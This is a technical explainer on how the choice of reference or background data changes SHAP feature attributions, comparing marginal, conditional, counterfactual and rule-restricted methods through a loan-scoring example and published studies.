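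### Who chooses, and what to report

Merrick and Taly think the person receiving the explanation should choose the references. But a rejected applicant doesn't have the lender's data and probably doesn't know there is a choice. In practice the lender chooses the references or uses its software's default. If a user of SageMaker Clarify doesn't supply a baseline, for example, the tool calculates one by clustering the input data.

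A lender could be tempted to choose the references that produce the least awkward reasons. It can limit this risk by setting one rule for selecting references before it sees any scores and applying it to every applicant. The rule should be based on the question applicants are most likely to ask, which after a rejection is usually why other people got the loan.

Woźnica and colleagues want the auditor to specify the data used in an audit. In a test on a model that predicts heart disease, they altered the dataset so that a clear upward trend disappeared from a partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Each variable's distribution still looked almost the same. The experiment didn't use SHAP, but SHAP also averages predictions over a dataset, and *RelShap* cites earlier work in which manipulated backgrounds distorted SHAP scores. An auditor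 therefore needs the background rows themselves, or an independent set, because summary statistics may not reveal tampering.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that the explanation can change with the background. A report of SHAP scores should therefore state who the references are, what period they come from, and whether they include rejected cases. It should also give the base value, the units of the scores, the method for filling in absent features, and the number of rows the software actually used. Putting the references' average values next to the applicant's makes the scores' signs much easier to understand.

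For the bank's applicant, a short version might read: "You scored 72. Applicants who just passed in the first half of 2026 scored 75.5 on average. Compared with them, your higher debt (8 against 3) lowered your score by 7.5 points and your shorter time in the job (4 years against 5) lowered it by 2, while your higher income (60 against 50) raised it by 6." The bank should give both sets of scores if comparing with another reasonable group would change the main reason, as comparing with all applicants would here.

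## References chosen by the model's own output

A bank can also choose background rows by what its model predicts for them, for example applicants whose scores are close to the average or to the passing score. This lets the bank set the base value directly, whereas with a simpler reference, such as a row of zeros, the base value is whatever the model happens to predict for it.

### Single points and what the model predicts for them

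Analysts often use a single artificial case as the whole background, such as all zeros, the average of every feature or, for images, a black picture. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) describes using zeros as standard practice for neural networks. The all-zeros case and the average case are the same if the developers have rescaled every feature to have a mean of zero.

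A row of zeros is a poor reference for features that record whether something is present (1) or absent (0), because an absence always scores zero, even if it greatly affects the prediction. One remedy is to use the data row farthest from the input being explained. Izzo and colleagues object that this produces incoherent explanations, because the reference then depends on the dataset.

The average row has a different problem, which Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, shows with a small model:

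f = (a − 1)² + b

Both features are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At the average input, a and b are both 0, so the prediction is 1. The average prediction is

E[f] = E[(a − 1)²] + E[b] = (1 + 1) + 0 = 2.

The average of (a − 1)² is the variance of a, which is 1, plus the squared distance from a's mean to 1, which is also 1. Running the model on the average input leaves out the variance, so it gives 1 instead of 2, and collecting more data doesn't close this gap. If the average input is the only reference, the scores add up to f(x) − 1, but explaining why a prediction differs from the average prediction requires scores that add up to f(x) − 2. The bank's 10-point debt deduction caused the same kind of gap, between a prediction of 59 for the average row and an average prediction of 54.

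In physical models, an unsuitable reference value can also change how the system behaves. In the porous-material example from *OperatorSHAP*, a permeability of zero makes a cell impermeable. With a baseline of zero, the largest scores went to cells around the point being explained, because those cells control whether fluid can reach it. With the sample's average permeability as the baseline, the whole field contributed. The two sets of scores had a median correlation of −0.24 over the test cases. In a second problem, about a substance that diffuses through a material and sticks to it, the median correlation was −0.02. *OperatorSHAP* recommends using an average as the baseline where zero is not physically possible. For heat, whose average in these data is close to zero, the two choices are nearly the same.

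Another approach is to learn the baseline values by optimization. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) compares learned values with several fixed ones. In one example from an income dataset, baseline values from a related method, SAGE, gave capital gains a large positive score for earning over $50,000, even though the person had no capital gains. The paper also uses a decision tree built so that its structure reveals the correct scores, which are unknown for most models. The learned values produced scores closer to the correct ones than the fixed values did.

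### A point on the decision boundary

Izzo and colleagues choose a reference for which the model's output is exactly at the point where the decision changes. They call this output the neutrality value. If the bank's passing score is 75, the neutrality value is 75, and the SHAP scores show why an applicant's result was above or below 75.

Many combinations of income, debt and years in the job give a score of 75. To pick one, Izzo and colleagues put every feature that raises the output at the same quantile p of its own distribution, and every feature that lowers it at quantile 1 − p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from its lowest value to its highest, so it passes through 75. Their proof covers a neural network with a single layer. It requires that the output change continuously and never reverse direction as any one feature increases, and that each feature have a continuous distribution.

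Suppose the bank's applicants have incomes spread evenly from 35 to 125, debts from 0 to 12 and years in the job from 2 to 8. The reference at quantile p has an income of 35 + 90p, a debt of 12(1 − p) and 2 + 6p years in the job, and its score is 47 + 84p. The score is 75 when p is ⅓, and that reference has an income of 65, a debt of 8 and four years in the job. The applicant with a score of 72 has the same debt and the same time in the job, so income gets −3 and the other two features get zero.

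Income scored +6 when the reference was the applicants who just passed, whose average income was 50. Both references are at or near the passing score, but they produce scores with opposite signs for the applicant's income. The quantile method uses each feature's distribution separately, so the point it finds may not resemble any real applicant near the passing score.

For networks with several layers, the method treats each unit as a small network and works backward from the output. This produces many baselines, which the method uses together. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

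Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on credit-card default records. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero on all the data. Confidence ends at zero by design, because the model is undecided at the neutral baseline. In a second test, they replaced the top-ranked features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. A sample of actual rows gave the best rankings on the synthetic data and the neutral baseline gave the best on the credit-card data, so they concluded that the two rank features about equally well. The main benefit of the neutral baseline is therefore that the scores add up to the distance from the decision threshold.

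### Nearby cases with the other outcome

Using real cases from the other side of the threshold keeps the comparison closer to actual people. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, by Albini, Long and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan, proposes a separate background for each person, made up of similar cases for which the model predicts the other outcome. These are called counterfactuals. For a rejected applicant, the main version of the method, Counterfactual SHAP, works as follows:

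1. Find the 100 accepted training cases closest to the applicant.
2. Use them as the background dataset for marginal SHAP.
3. For each feature, report the direction in which these cases differ from the applicant, called the trend.

In an example from Albini and colleagues, a fraud-prone millionaire is refused a trading account, and accepted millionaires are a more useful comparison than the average customer.

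In the FICO home-equity data, the average output of the nearest accepted cases was 0.52 from the threshold in log odds, compared with 0.94 for all accepted cases. Albini and colleagues cut the neighbors' distance to 0.07 by moving each one along a straight line toward the applicant until it reached the threshold. The moved cases, which are artificial, performed about as well as the real neighbors in tests of the scores.

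Those tests measure how well the scores would guide someone who wants to reverse a decision. A simulated applicant changes the k features whose scores count most against them until the model accepts the application. The test then adds up the shifts in percentiles, so moving from the 30th percentile of income to the 50th adds 20 points. Scores that lead to a reversal with a smaller total shift have greater "counterfactual-ability".

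The final version of the paper uses three datasets: FICO data with 23 features, Lending Club loans with 20, and wine quality ratings with 11. The models are tree ensembles whose output can only rise, or only fall, as a given feature increases. The table shows the percentage improvement in counterfactual-ability over an ordinary background drawn from all cases with the other predicted outcome.

| Neighbors in the background | FICO, 1 feature changed | FICO, 5 changed | Lending Club, 1 changed | Lending Club, 5 changed | Wine, 1 changed | Wine, 5 changed |
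|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −31.7 | −28.0 | +8.0 | −0.4 | +8.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 | +5.3 | −14.0 | +21.6 | +9.6 | +19.1 |
| 100 | −1.0 | +6.4 | −7.8 | +17.1 | +7.9 | +9.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | +3.7 | −1.2 | +7.7 | +0.7 | −37.0 |

Ten to 100 neighbors usually worked best. A single neighbor often did badly, which Albini and colleagues attribute to one case giving too little information about the shape of the boundary. On both credit datasets, though, the ordinary background worked better, regardless of the number of neighbors, for someone who would change only one feature, which is probably what many applicants would try first.

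An earlier version of the paper also reports tests of artificial counterfactuals, made by changing the applicant's features just enough to reverse the decision. On several datasets these did worse than a background of all accepted cases, because each one differed from the applicant in so few features.

The results also depend on how the simulated applicants behave. They improve only the features that count against them, and a shift of ten percentiles is assumed to take the same effort for every feature. Albini and colleagues tried several rules for how far applicants move each feature and how to add up the effort, and got similar results. They did not test the scores on people, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how different users would act on an explanation.

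Because each applicant has a separate background, their scores are also harder to compare with one another.

### Why a contrast is not yet advice

SHAP scores against accepted applicants show how the rejected applicant differs from them, but not which changes would be enough for acceptance. For example, the bank's applicant needs three more points to reach 75, and the scores against people who just passed were +6 for income, −7.5 for debt and −2 for years in the job.

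| Change | New score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce debt from 8 to 6 | 75 | Yes |
| Raise income from 60 to 65 | 75 | Yes |
| Stay in the job one more year | 74 | No |

The applicant could pass by raising their income, even though income already has a positive score. Staying in the job another year would not be enough, even though time in the job has a negative score and the extra year would bring the applicant level with those who passed. The debt score of −7.5 overstates the reduction needed, because it reflects the full difference of 5 between the applicant's debt and that of those who passed, and a reduction of 2 is enough.

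A score's sign also doesn't show which way to change a feature, as the one-feature model of Kumar and colleagues showed. The trends in Counterfactual SHAP help, but they are reliable only if the model's output always rises or always falls as each feature increases.

Real changes can affect several features at once. If the bank's applicant raised their income to 65 by moving to a new employer, they would gain 3 points for income but lose 8 for time in the job. Some features, such as age, are outside a person's control. Useful advice therefore requires searching for changes the person can make, then running the model to check that they work.

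### Observed rows with average predictions

Hentschel's working paper, from July 2026, combines a chosen prediction level with real rows. Its question is why the model predicts f(x) and not its average prediction, f₀. Hentschel answers it with a background of observed cases that each have a prediction close to f₀, and calls this background "canonical". To select m rows:

1. Run the model on all the training rows and calculate the average prediction, f₀.
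2. Subtract f₀ from each row's prediction to get its gap.
3. Take the m rows with gaps closest to zero.
4. Shift the center of this group up or down the scale of predictions, and keep the m rows whose average gap is nearest zero.

The last step is needed because there may be more rows just above the average than just below it. The method uses no random draws, so the same model and data always give the same background. Hentschel would prefer to weight rows by their closeness to f₀, but says current SHAP software accepts only equally weighted rows. This limit is not universal, since the k-means summary in the SHAP package carries weights.

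Hentschel tested five backgrounds on the model f = (a − 1)² + b. The table gives the average scores over the explained cases.

| Background | Rows | Base value | Average score for a | Average score for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1 | 1.00 | +1.07 | 0.00 |
| Constructed neutral point | 1 | 2.00 | +1.68 | −1.62 |
| Random sample | 100 | 2.17 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Simulated rows near f₀ | 100 | 2.00 | +0.60 | −0.53 |
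| Observed rows near f₀ | 101 | 2.00 | +0.62 | −0.56 |

In every row, the base value and the two scores add up to about 2.06, which must be the average prediction for the explained cases. Hentschel reports using a million cases, but a million random cases should average 2.00 to within about 0.01, so the table probably comes from far fewer. The error is the same in every row and doesn't affect the comparison between backgrounds.

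The observed rows give nearly the same scores as rows simulated from the true distribution, as Hentschel wanted. With real data, the true distribution is unknown, and selecting observed rows avoids having to model it.

The constructed point follows the approach of Izzo and colleagues, and it shows how arbitrary a single neutral point can be. Judging from the scores, its value of b is about 1.62, which only about 5% of cases exceed. If both features must be at the same quantile, two points give a prediction of 2: a = b = 1.62 and a = b = −0.62. The second is in a much denser part of the data, and using it would reverse the signs of the average scores, to about −0.6 for a and +0.6 for b. There are two solutions because f falls until a reaches 1 and rises after that, which breaks the quantile method's rule against reversals. Hentschel's comparison is therefore a little unfair to that method,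 but many real models break the rule too.

### The gaps for digit images

Hentschel's second test uses 1,797 small images of handwritten digits and a neural network that classifies 98% of the test images correctly. The network produces ten outputs for each image, one per digit, so the average prediction is a list of ten numbers. Hentschel measured how far each background's average prediction was from that list, adjusting for how much the outputs vary.

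| Background | Images | Distance from the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 1 | 2.13 |
| Average image | 1 | 0.83 |
| Simulated images near the average prediction | 100 | 0.28 |
| Random sample | 100 | 0.27 |
| Observed images near the average prediction | 100 | 0.16 |

The black image is a poor choice for explaining departures from the average prediction. The advantage over a random sample is less impressive, because about 300 random images would typically get as close as Hentschel's 100. The average of 100 random images should be about 0.3 away on this scale by chance. If f₀ is the average over the full training set of roughly 1,250 images, that set has a distance of zero by definition. So the distances don't show that Hentschel's background is better than the full set. That depends on whether its references suit the question.

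It is also unclear what the selected images look like. The network is confident about most images, but the average prediction does not strongly favor any digit. The images whose predictions are closest to that average are presumably ambiguous scrawls that few people would choose as typical digits.

A practical benefit of using the same background for all ten outputs is that each pixel's ten scores can add up to zero, so evidence for one digit is evidence against others. Hentschel gets this result by centering the outputs so that they add up to zero for every image. Hentschel also had to turn off Kernel SHAP's default feature selection, which can break this property by choosing different pixels for each digit.

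### The same base value with different scores

Two backgrounds can have the same base value and still give different scores, because SHAP uses the base value only for the coalition in which every feature is absent. For every other coalition except the full one, the prediction depends on the values the references supply for the absent features.

In Hentschel's model, the prediction for a case with a = 0 and b = 0 is 1. The base value is 2 for both the whole population and the observed rows with predictions near f₀. But b averages about 0.56 in those rows, compared with 0 in the population, because selecting rows by their predictions favors higher values of b. For example, a row with a near 0 needs b near 1 to get a prediction of 2. The average of (a − 1)² is correspondingly lower in the selected rows, at 1.44 instead of 2.

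| Present features | v(S), whole population | v(S), rows near f₀ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 1.56 |
| b | 2 | 1.44 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for a** | **−1** | **−0.44** |
| **Score for b** | **0** | **−0.56** |

Both pairs of scores add up to −1. The case has exactly the population's average b, so b explains none of the difference from the population. Cases with predictions near 2 usually have a higher b, so b explains more than half of the difference from them.

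TrustyAI, the explanation toolkit described by Geada and colleagues, lets users set the base value by generating a background for any model output they specify as the target. It starts from the supplied rows whose outputs are closest to that target, five by default, and searches for inputs whose predictions are within 1% of it. Its documentation recommends a target of 0 for regression, because the scores then compare the prediction with zero.

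The bank could get a base value of 0 by using as its reference an applicant with an income of 20, a debt of 36 and one year in the job. The explained applicant's 72 points would then consist of +24 for income, +42 for debt and +6 for years. Someone with no income, a debt of 28 and one year in the job also scores 0, but using that person as the reference gives +36 for income, +30 for debt and +6 for years, which makes income the largest contribution instead of debt.

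### Whether one background can be canonical

Hentschel calls the question about departures from the average prediction "canonical" and discusses others in an appendix. If someone asks why the model classified a case as positive, the references should be near the decision threshold. For digits, "Why a 5 and not a 9?" requires images on the border between 5 and 9, and "Why a 5 and not a 4?" requires different ones. A rejected applicant usually asks this kind of question, for which the average prediction has no special importance.

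Even for Hentschel's own question, the full training set gives the same base value as Hentschel's background. With the full set, SHAP compares the case with people whose predictions are above and below the average, not only with people close to it. Hentschel's background suits someone asking, "What separates me from people with an ordinary score?", but the full set is still the better choice for a developer's audit.

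Hentschel's method also needs rows with predictions near the average, and some models have none. The Titanic model predicts almost exactly 0 or 1 for every passenger, and its average prediction is about 0.75. The closest rows are all passengers predicted to survive, so a background of 100 of them would have a base value of about 1. Whether those 100 were women, boys or girls would depend on tiny differences between predictions, and the young boy's scores depend on which group is used. Hentschel recommends reporting the gap between the background's average prediction and f₀ when few rows are near f₀. Here the gap would be about 0.25 whichever passengers were chosen, so readers could tell that the background did not match f₀ but not which passengers the boy was compared with.

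## Unrealistic combinations and the conditional alternative

Marginal SHAP mixes values from the background rows with values from the explained input, and some of the resulting cases could not exist, even if the background rows are chosen carefully. The model's output for these cases still affects the scores. Conditional SHAP avoids this by filling in only values that are likely given the features already present, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

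### Cases that cannot occur

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model whose features include a person's age and whether they have a driver's license. If the input being explained is a 14-year-old and the reference is an adult driver, one of the composites is a 14-year-old with a license.

In an example from Kumar and colleagues, developers calculate a feature x₃ by multiplying two others, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the explained input is (1, 2, 2) and the reference is (−1, 1, −1). When x₁ and x₂ are present and x₃ is absent, the composite is (1, 2, −1), which is impossible because x₃ should be 1 × 2 = 2. Almost every reference produces an impossible composite in this way.

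The training data contain no case like (1, 2, −1), so nothing in training determines what the model returns for it. Two models can agree on every possible case and still disagree on the composites. Consider the family of models

f = x₃ + k(x₃ − x₁x₂)

The part in brackets is zero for every real case. The number k therefore has no effect on any real prediction, and no accuracy test could reveal it. For the input (1, 2, 2), the prediction is always 2 and the population average is always 0, but the marginal SHAP scores depend heavily on k:

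| k | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Score for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 | 22 |

A developer can exploit this freedom to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-workers, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the kind of composites Kernel SHAP creates. The resulting scores made the models look fair.

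The danger comes from interactions between features. In an additive model like the bank's, income and debt each contribute the same amount in a strange combination as they do in ordinary applications.

### Averaging over matching cases

Conditional SHAP uses the value function

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) | X_S = x_S ]

where X is a case drawn at random from the population. This is the definition that Lundberg and Lee approximated with the marginal version in 2017.

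Merrick and Taly's moving company example shows how conditional and marginal SHAP differ. Of every ten applicants, five are men who lift well, four are men who lift badly and one is a woman who lifts badly. The explained input is again a man who lifts well. To find v(S) when only lifting ability is present, conditional SHAP averages the predictions for the five applicants who lift well. Marginal SHAP averages the predictions for all ten after changing their lifting ability to good, so it includes a woman who lifts well, a kind of applicant the company has never had.

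Merrick and Taly test the earlier model, which recommends only men who lift well, and a second model that recommends every man and no women. Both recommend this applicant, with an output of 1.

| Features present | Men only, conditional | Men only, marginal | Men who lift well, conditional | Men who lift well, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| sex | 1 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
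| lifting | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for sex** | **0.05** | **0.10** | **0.028** | **0.05** |
| **Score for lifting** | **0** + **0.05** | **0** | **0.472** | **0.45** |

Each score is the average of what the feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. For the men-only model under conditional SHAP, lifting adds 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, because sex is already known, so it scores 0.05. Sex gets 0.05 in the same way. Under marginal SHAP, sex adds 0.1 in both orders and lifting adds nothing in either, so sex scores 0.10 and lifting scores 0.

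For the model that requires both, the marginal scores are

sex: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.05

lifting: ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

Sex gets a low score because most of the references are men. Conditional SHAP gives it an even lower score, 0.028, because everyone who lifts well in this population is a man.

Merrick and Taly object that the equal conditional scores for the men-only model hide its bias, since the model ignores lifting. But the marginal scores reveal the bias only by using the model's prediction for a woman who lifts well. A second model that recommends anyone who is male or lifts well would agree with the men-only model about every applicant so far, and conditional SHAP would give both models the same scores. Marginal SHAP would give the second model 0.05 for each feature, compared with 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting in the men-only model. An auditor would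 want to know about that difference, because a woman who lifts well could apply in the future, and only the second model would recommend her.

Conditional SHAP works better in the product example, where nobody needs to know how the model treats impossible cases. Its scores are ⅓, ⅓ and 1⅓ for every value of k.

### What happens to the contrast

Conditional scores still add up to the prediction minus the population average, but the comparison group changes during the calculation. The group contains all ten applicants when no features are known, the nine men when sex is known, and the five good lifters when lifting is known. Marginal SHAP keeps all ten applicants as references throughout, so its scores are averages of one-to-one comparisons.

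No choice of references could reproduce the conditional score of 0.05 for lifting in the men-only model, because a feature the model doesn't use scores zero against every reference.

A conditional score instead measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction, averaged over the orders in which someone could learn the values. If we know only that an applicant lifts well, we can infer that he is a man and that the model will recommend him. His lifting ability helps us guess the model's output from partial information, but it is not the reason for the recommendation.

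The change also makes it harder to compare the input with a particular foil. With marginal SHAP, the bank can use one accepted applicant as the reference. Conditional SHAP needs a whole population, because a single reference usually stops matching the explained input as soon as one feature is present.

### Estimating the conditional averages

The moving company has so few kinds of applicant that counting is enough. With features such as income and debt, there may be no exact matches, so the user has to estimate which values are likely. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes software for R and Python that offers several ways to do this. Most of them generate likely values for the absent features, run the model on the resulting composites and average the predictions.

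| Method | Source of the absent values |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Training rows, with more weight on those that resemble the explained input on the present features |
| Gaussian | A multivariate normal distribution fitted to the data |
| Gaussian copula | Each feature's own observed distribution, with normal-style links between features |
| Conditional inference trees | Training rows in the same leaf of a tree fitted for that coalition |
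| Variational autoencoder | One neural network that handles every coalition |

Suppose the Gaussian method finds that incomes have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, debts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. For an applicant who earns 60, it draws debts with a mean of

5 + 0.5 × (2/20) × (60 − 50) = 5.5

and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Marginal SHAP would keep using the debts of the whole population.

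Another approach is to train a regression model to predict f(x) from the present features alone, without simulating the absent ones, as Olsen and Christensen did with TabPFN. The user can train a separate regression for each coalition (1,022 regressions for ten features) or a single regression that also receives a list of which features are present.

These estimates are hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown for real data. Jullum and colleagues compare methods by the mean squared difference between the estimated v(S) and the model's predictions. The true conditional average would minimize this error, so a lower error indicates a better method. But the lowest achievable error is also unknown, so the test can rank the methods without showing whether the best one is accurate enough.

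### The causal argument for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right one. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a model. A person's income may affect their debt, but changing the income entry on a form doesn't change the debt entry. The inputs cause the output, and an explanation of the model needs only that causal relationship.

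In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S to certain values, as opposed to observing that they have those values. For a model's inputs,

E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Setting some inputs breaks their link with the absent ones but keeps the links among the absent ones, as SHAP does when it takes all the absent values from one row. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates makes it worse.

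Sundararajan and Najmi used a model that adds two features to show that marginal SHAP can give unequal scores to features the model treats alike. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal SHAP against this complaint too, arguing that a value farther from its average should get more credit for moving the prediction away from the average. The same reasoning supports the scores of 0.05 and 0.45 at the moving company.

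Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. With two features, its scores are the average of those from two causal accounts. In the men-only model, sex gets the full 0.10 if it influences lifting ability, while lifting ability would get the 0.10 if it influenced sex. Conditional SHAP gives each feature half, which Rozenfeld says treats correlation as causation. This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as causal effects, but they are still useful because people can learn from a correlation without assuming that either feature causes the other.

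The causal argument also doesn't solve the product example, because it justifies entering (1, 2, −1) into the model but the output is still arbitrary. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which users can at least partly fix.

### The case for conditional SHAP, and whether both can be right

Jullum and colleagues prefer conditional SHAP because a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. They credit a 2021 paper by Aas, Jullum and Løland with identifying this problem and proposing the first methods to correct it. Frye and co-workers also object to testing models on impossible cases, according to Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

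Another argument for conditional SHAP is that it can detect indirect influence. A lender may leave race out of its model but use a neighborhood variable that is a proxy for it. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the effect with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, conditional SHAP assigned BMI credit because it is correlated with the features in the model. They suggest using this property to look for bias, but acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

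Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, because marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". They support this with two experiments.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans and ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP scores. They then set the features to their average values, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in log odds from replacing its average with the applicant's value. The marginal ranking therefore puts the most effective changes first.

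The second experiment used gene activity in patients with leukemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. Marginal SHAP also did better when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. A biologist who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of switching to conditional SHAP.

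Kumar and colleagues think neither version works as a general measure of importance, because marginal SHAP depends on arbitrary outputs and conditional SHAP depends on which features someone includes. Suppose the moving company's records also contain each applicant's title, "Mr." or "Ms.", which matches sex exactly. The men-only model ignores the title. Conditional SHAP now divides the 0.10 equally among sex, title and lifting, so the score for sex falls from 0.05 to 0.033 although the model has not changed. Two fairness audits could reach different figures just because one included the extra column.

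Chen and colleagues' answer seems more useful than rejecting both versions, since the two versions address different questions. They recommend marginal SHAP for most explanations of a model, and the moving company example supports this. Kumar and colleagues' objections still apply to both versions, so users of marginal SHAP need to check for impossible composites, and users of conditional SHAP need to justify their list of features.

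### Restricting the composites

Some methods keep marginal SHAP's substitution but discard unrealistic results. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, which averages only over composites inside a region Z where real data are common:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

When the model's inputs don't affect one another, this means creating the usual composites, removing those outside the region Z, and averaging the predictions for the rest. The user has to estimate Z, for example by training a classifier to recognize unrealistic cases. A larger Z brings the scores closer to marginal SHAP, while a smaller one protects more against arbitrary outputs.

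Taufiq and colleagues tested this on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. They then made the model's output also depend on the second feature, but only outside the region containing 99.9% of the data. Before the change, marginal SHAP ranked the second feature as most important in none of the 500 cases, ManifoldShap in 4% and conditional SHAP in over 30%. After the change, marginal SHAP did so in more than 50% of cases, but ManifoldShap in only about 10%.

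They also repeated Slack and co-workers' attack using records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The model relied only on race for realistic cases and on two invented columns for unrealistic ones. Marginal SHAP ranked an invented column first more often than race, while ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. The test favored ManifoldShap because the attack and the defense used the same estimated boundary between realistic and unrealistic cases.

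A drawback of ManifoldShap is that it can treat a combination that hasn't occurred like one that cannot occur. In the moving company example, if Z contains only the three kinds of applicant seen so far, the method discards the woman who lifts well. For the model that requires both features, sex then gets a score of 0 and lifting gets 0.5, even though the model would reject every woman. Every past applicant who lifts well is a man, so requiring both features gives the same results on past applicants as requiring lifting alone.

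*RelShap*, published in August 2026, describes a method that tries to exclude only combinations that break a rule. It finds the rules in the structure of a database, the query that produced the table, and the data. In the paper's main example, a loan model uses both age and life stage, and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Kernel SHAP explains the rejection of a 35-year-old partly with composites whose age is 35 and whose life stage is "older", and it gives life stage the highest score, 0.23. RelShap changes the life stage to "middle" whenever the age is 35. Life stage then scores zero and age ranks first, though the method won't always give such a feature a score of zero.

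*RelShap* compares the methods on an artificial model that depends only on age for valid cases and adds a term for invalid ones. Invalid combinations occurred in 31.8% of Kernel SHAP's coalitions, 5.1% of ManifoldShap's, 4.8% of conditional SHAP's and none of RelShap's. Only RelShap always gave age the larger score. Because the added term applied exactly where the data broke RelShap's rule, the result is better evidence that the method enforces its rules than that the rules are right.

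Across nine datasets, standard methods broke at least one rule in 64% to 93% of coalitions on average, depending on the estimator and the rules included. Enforcing the rules can also save time, because coalitions that lead to the same valid cases need to be evaluated only once.

But rules found in data can be accidental, and *RelShap* warns that false ones would distort the scores. An optional mode that traces rows back to their source tables seems especially prone to accidental rules. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so that age also determines the applicant's employment and total transactions. Adding another 35-year-old to the data could change the explanation.

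### Testing the versions on people

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an April 2026 audit, tested whether the choice of version matters to people who use the scores. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four largest SHAP scores and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

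The audit compared eight versions and a condition with no explanation. It assigned them at random and did not tell participants which one they saw. The joint-marginal version draws each absent feature separately, as QII does. The counterfactual version uses cases that the model classifies differently, and the filtered version uses background rows whose predictions fall within a chosen range.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a figure above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than for the average explanation.

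| Version | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero reference | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average-value reference | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform draws | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Conditional SHAP raised confidence the most, which the audit treats as a warning that explanations can make people trust a model more without helping them judge it. Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest, although it breaks every link between features and so creates the least realistic composites. An explanation evidently doesn't need realistic composites to seem clear.

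The accuracy results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for marginal SHAP runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so the versions could still differ substantially. The scores participants saw also came from neural networks trained to approximate each method quickly. For conditional SHAP, the network picked the same top feature as the slower calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal SHAP. More accurate conditional scores might have produced different reactions.

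The audit measured how people respond to the scores, so it doesn't show which version describes a model correctly. It also excluded manifold and causal methods as too slow for live risk systems. *RelShap* leaves a user study of its own method to future work.

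## How many background rows, and how much the scores vary

Changing the background rows can change SHAP scores for two reasons. If the new rows come from a different population, the scores compare the prediction with that population instead. If they are another random draw from the same population, the difference is sampling error, which using more rows will reduce.

The bank's applicant, with an income of 60, a debt of 8 and four years in the job, gets a score of −12 for income when the background is all applicants and +6 when it is those who just passed. Using more rows would not make these two scores agree. But if the bank draws 100 rows at random from all applicants, it might get −10 from one draw and −14 from the next, and both are estimates of −12.

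In the Lending Club example, Merrick and Taly report a sampling error of at most 0.0007 on any score. The debt-to-income ratio scored 0.00 against all applicants and 0.03 against accepted ones. That difference is much larger than the sampling error, so it must come from the change of population.

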